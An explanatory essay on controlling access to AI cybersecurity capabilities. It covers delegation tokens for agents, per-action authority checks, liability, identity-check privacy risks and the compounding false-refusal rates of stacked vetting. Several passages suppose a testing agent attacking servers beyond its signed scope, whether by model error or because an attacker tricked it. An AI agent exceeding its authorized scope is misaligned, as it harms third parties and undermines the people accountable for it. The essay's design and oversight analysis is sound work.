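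*Asymmetry by Design*, the paper on giving defenders an advantage, proposes something similar for AI, with restrictions that tighten as the risk rises. A developer would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even then, it would try to serve some defenders. These categories help a provider decide how much checking a capability needs, but the provider still has to choose whether to check a person, a company or both.

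*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have proposed know-your-customer checks like the ones the Commerce Department considered for cloud companies. Those checks wouldn't reveal who is sending requests to an existing model, so they would complement the AI provider's checks rather than replace them.

Neither kind of proposal deals fully with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task with little supervision. If a tester tells an agent to look for flaws in a client's servers, the agent may send thousands of requests while the tester is away. The provider would want to know which agent sent them, who gave it the task and what that person allowed it to do.

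### How a delegation works

South and colleagues propose a way to attach this information to an agent's requests. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for signing in and giving one service permission to use another. It works like this:

1. The person signs in to an identity provider, which issues a token describing them.
2. The person registers the agent with the identity provider. The agent gets its own token, which includes an identifier and may describe the agent's abilities and limits.
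3. The person signs a third token, the delegation, which refers to the first two and states what the agent may do and for how long.
4. The agent presents the delegation when it contacts a service. The service checks the signatures, the limits and whether the delegation is still valid, then decides whether to grant access.

For example, one of the security firm's testers might ask an agent to test two of a client's servers on a Tuesday. The delegation could contain the following:

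| Item | Example | How a service checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The tester, signed in through the firm | The identity provider's signature on the tester's token |
| Agent | The firm's testing agent, number 14 | The agent's own token |
| Scope | Two listed servers and no others | A comparison with what the agent is trying to reach |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on Tuesday | The time, and whether anyone has revoked the delegation |
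| Consent | The tester's digital signature | The tester's public key |

The scope is the hardest part to write. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a folder or a web address. An ordinary program can enforce a list of resources exactly, but it can't easily judge whether an agent's next step belongs to a task. They therefore recommend strict limits on resources, with written instructions as extra guidance. An AI model could turn a person's plain-language instructions into rules for that person to check. The person might miss a mistake, especially in a long list, and people who get too many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

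Penetration testing suits this approach because contracts already list the systems a tester may attack. But South and colleagues mostly have in mind services that would check an agent's permission, such as an airline or an online calendar. A server under attack doesn't check whether the attacker has a delegation. So either the AI provider would have to check the scope before the model helps, or the firm would have to put the agent on a network where it can reach only the two servers. Restricting the network is more reliable because it still works if someone tricks the model.

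*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority each time it acts. The system would look up the agent's permission in the same company record that covers employees, confirm that the evidence is still current, and issue a credential that works only once. It would limit both individual actions and their total. For instance, the security firm could let an agent test up to ten servers in a week, and the eleventh request would fail even if it was otherwise allowed. If the client canceled the contract on Wednesday and the firm updated its record, the system would block the agent's next action. However, a dishonest firm could authorize whatever it liked, because it maintains the record.

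NIST is still deciding how existing standards should apply to AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to link an agent to a human, how to revoke its keys, and how to limit its access to what it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They plan to start with agents inside a company and address agents from untrusted outside sources later. That would help the security firm manage its own agents, but it leaves out much of the AI provider's problem, because the provider receives requests from other organizations' agents.

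The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk by one of the draft's authors. Demand for a standard is clear, but for now an AI provider that wants to use delegations has to choose many of the details itself.

### Who answers when the agent misuses its access?

An AI agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so a person or company has to answer for it. Under the law of agency, someone who authorizes another person to act for them can be liable for what that person does. They may be liable even for acts they never authorized, if an outsider could reasonably believe they had. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to software that acts on its own.

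A 2024 Canadian tribunal ruling suggests that companies won't be able to avoid liability by blaming their software. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for incorrect information from its website's chatbot, but the tribunal held it responsible because the chatbot was part of the website. The case involved a refund of a few hundred dollars and a chatbot that only gave advice, so it is a limited guide to liability for an agent that breaks into a server.

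A delegation would help establish what happened. Suppose the testing agent attacks a third server. If the tester's signed delegation includes that server, the firm can ask the tester why. If it doesn't, the agent exceeded its instructions, and the firm has to find out whether the model made a mistake, an attacker tricked it, or someone set up the network badly. The third server's owner would probably still pursue the firm, because the firm put the agent to work. The firm might then try to recover some of the cost from the AI provider, which would depend more on their contract than on the token.

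The delegation also can't show that the person who signed it understood it, or that the signature came from them and not from malware on their computer. If the firm's testers all share one sign-in, the delegation will name an account that six people use.

### What each extra check costs, and who pays

Each added entity creates a cost, and much of it falls on people who would have used the model honestly.

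OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher tiers generally require an organization, which shuts out independent researchers. The select agent rules allow an individual to register, although most registrants are institutions. The individual then becomes their own Responsible Official and has to meet the same security requirements. An AI provider could offer independent researchers a similar route with strict conditions. Anthropic points out that people it turns down can still use its generally available models and any lower tier it has approved them for. That is a reasonable answer for someone who analyzes malware, but it doesn't much help someone who writes exploits.

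Requiring proof of identity means that someone has to collect images of people's passports and faces. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a hacker had gained access to data held for it by an outside customer-service company. Discord said that the breach may have exposed photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. It said larger figures in circulation were false and part of an attempt to extort it. The contractor Discord named denied that anyone had hacked its systems, so users had no way to judge which company had failed to protect their documents.

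The breach shows a risk that grows with each company that handles the documents, although it didn't involve elevated access to AI. People can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password. A leak from a cybersecurity program would also give criminals a list of people whose accounts are worth stealing. Providers can reduce the harm by deleting the images after the check and keeping only the result, unless they need face data to recognize people they have banned.

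South and colleagues warn that when a person delegates to agents, an identity provider that handles every sign-in could track what those agents do across many services. They suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that let a person prove one fact without revealing the rest. A tester could then prove that they work for an approved firm without giving their name, but the AI provider would find it harder to ban them personally.

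Monitoring also reduces privacy, which matters because security work often involves clients' secrets. Anthropic waives its data-retention rule for internal work by organizations already exempt from retention for its most capable models. It is also developing a system that will let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. These options will probably help large companies more than individuals, who rarely have a negotiated exemption or their own cloud storage.

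Security requirements also burden small firms more because many of the costs don't depend on size. If an outside audit cost $30,000 a year (an invented figure), a firm with six testers would pay $5,000 per tester and a firm with 75 would pay $400. Providers can keep this cost down by accepting declarations, as Anthropic often does, but they learn less from a declaration than from an audit.

OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in some regions under its current identity and eligibility requirements. Applicants there can't get approved regardless of their employer or what they can prove. OpenAI says they can still use ChatGPT and that it may add regions later. In May it extended an earlier version of its cybersecurity program across Europe. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* (2026) lists Deutsche Telekom, the bank BBVA and the security company Sophos among the members. It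 quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the company wanted "trusted defenders" to have useful tools while it blocked dangerous activity.

UC Today also warns that companies could come to depend on a few AI providers' access rules for their own security. Extra checks make this dependence worse, because a defender who has spent weeks qualifying with one provider may have to start again with another. The select agent program avoids some of this repetition by letting a visiting researcher use an existing approval at a second institution. OpenAI and Anthropic could recognize parts of each other's vetting, such as proof that a testing firm is real, while still making their own decisions about access.

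### Four checks that are each wrong 3% of the time

Even if each check is fairly accurate, a combination of them can refuse many honest people. Suppose applicants have to pass an identity check, a device check, a company check and a review of past work. Suppose also that each check wrongly refuses 3% of honest applicants, and that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another. An honest applicant's chance of passing all four is then 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, so the checks together refuse about 11.5% of honest applicants.

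The errors often won't be independent. A researcher whose name appears differently on their passport and their company's registration might fail both the identity check and the company check. If the same 30 people in every 1,000 failed all four checks, the total would be 3%, the minimum possible. If each check refused a different 30 people, the total would be 12%, the maximum. Independent errors would put the total close to the maximum.

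A lower overall refusal rate isn't always fairer. When the same people fail every check, they are likely to have something in common, such as living in a country whose documents the software reads badly. A provider that looked only at the overall rate might not notice that it had excluded nearly everyone in that group.

Checks can also be linked by design. An individual who loses OpenAI's approval because of a problem with their hardware key has to repeat the identity check, so one failure can lead to another. Renewals also increase the risk of refusal. If a provider repeated all four checks every year, with new independent errors each time, about 31% of honest users would be refused at least once in three years.

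When the aim is to stop attackers, independence between checks helps the provider. If each of four independent checks misses 20% of impostors, only 0.16% get past all of them. But the identity check, the selfie and the hardware key all depend on the account holder's honesty, so someone willing to sell their account can defeat all three. A fifth check of the same kind would inconvenience honest users and barely slow impostors.

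A provider therefore gains most from checks that fail for different reasons, such as a passport and a phone call to a past client. Those checks are also the most likely to refuse different honest people, which pushes the total share of honest applicants refused toward 12%. If a second review at each stage let people correct mistakes and passed half of the honest applicants who had failed, the four checks would refuse about 5.9% of honest applicants instead of 11.5%. Impostors would also get a second chance, so the reviewer should ask for new evidence instead of running the same check again.
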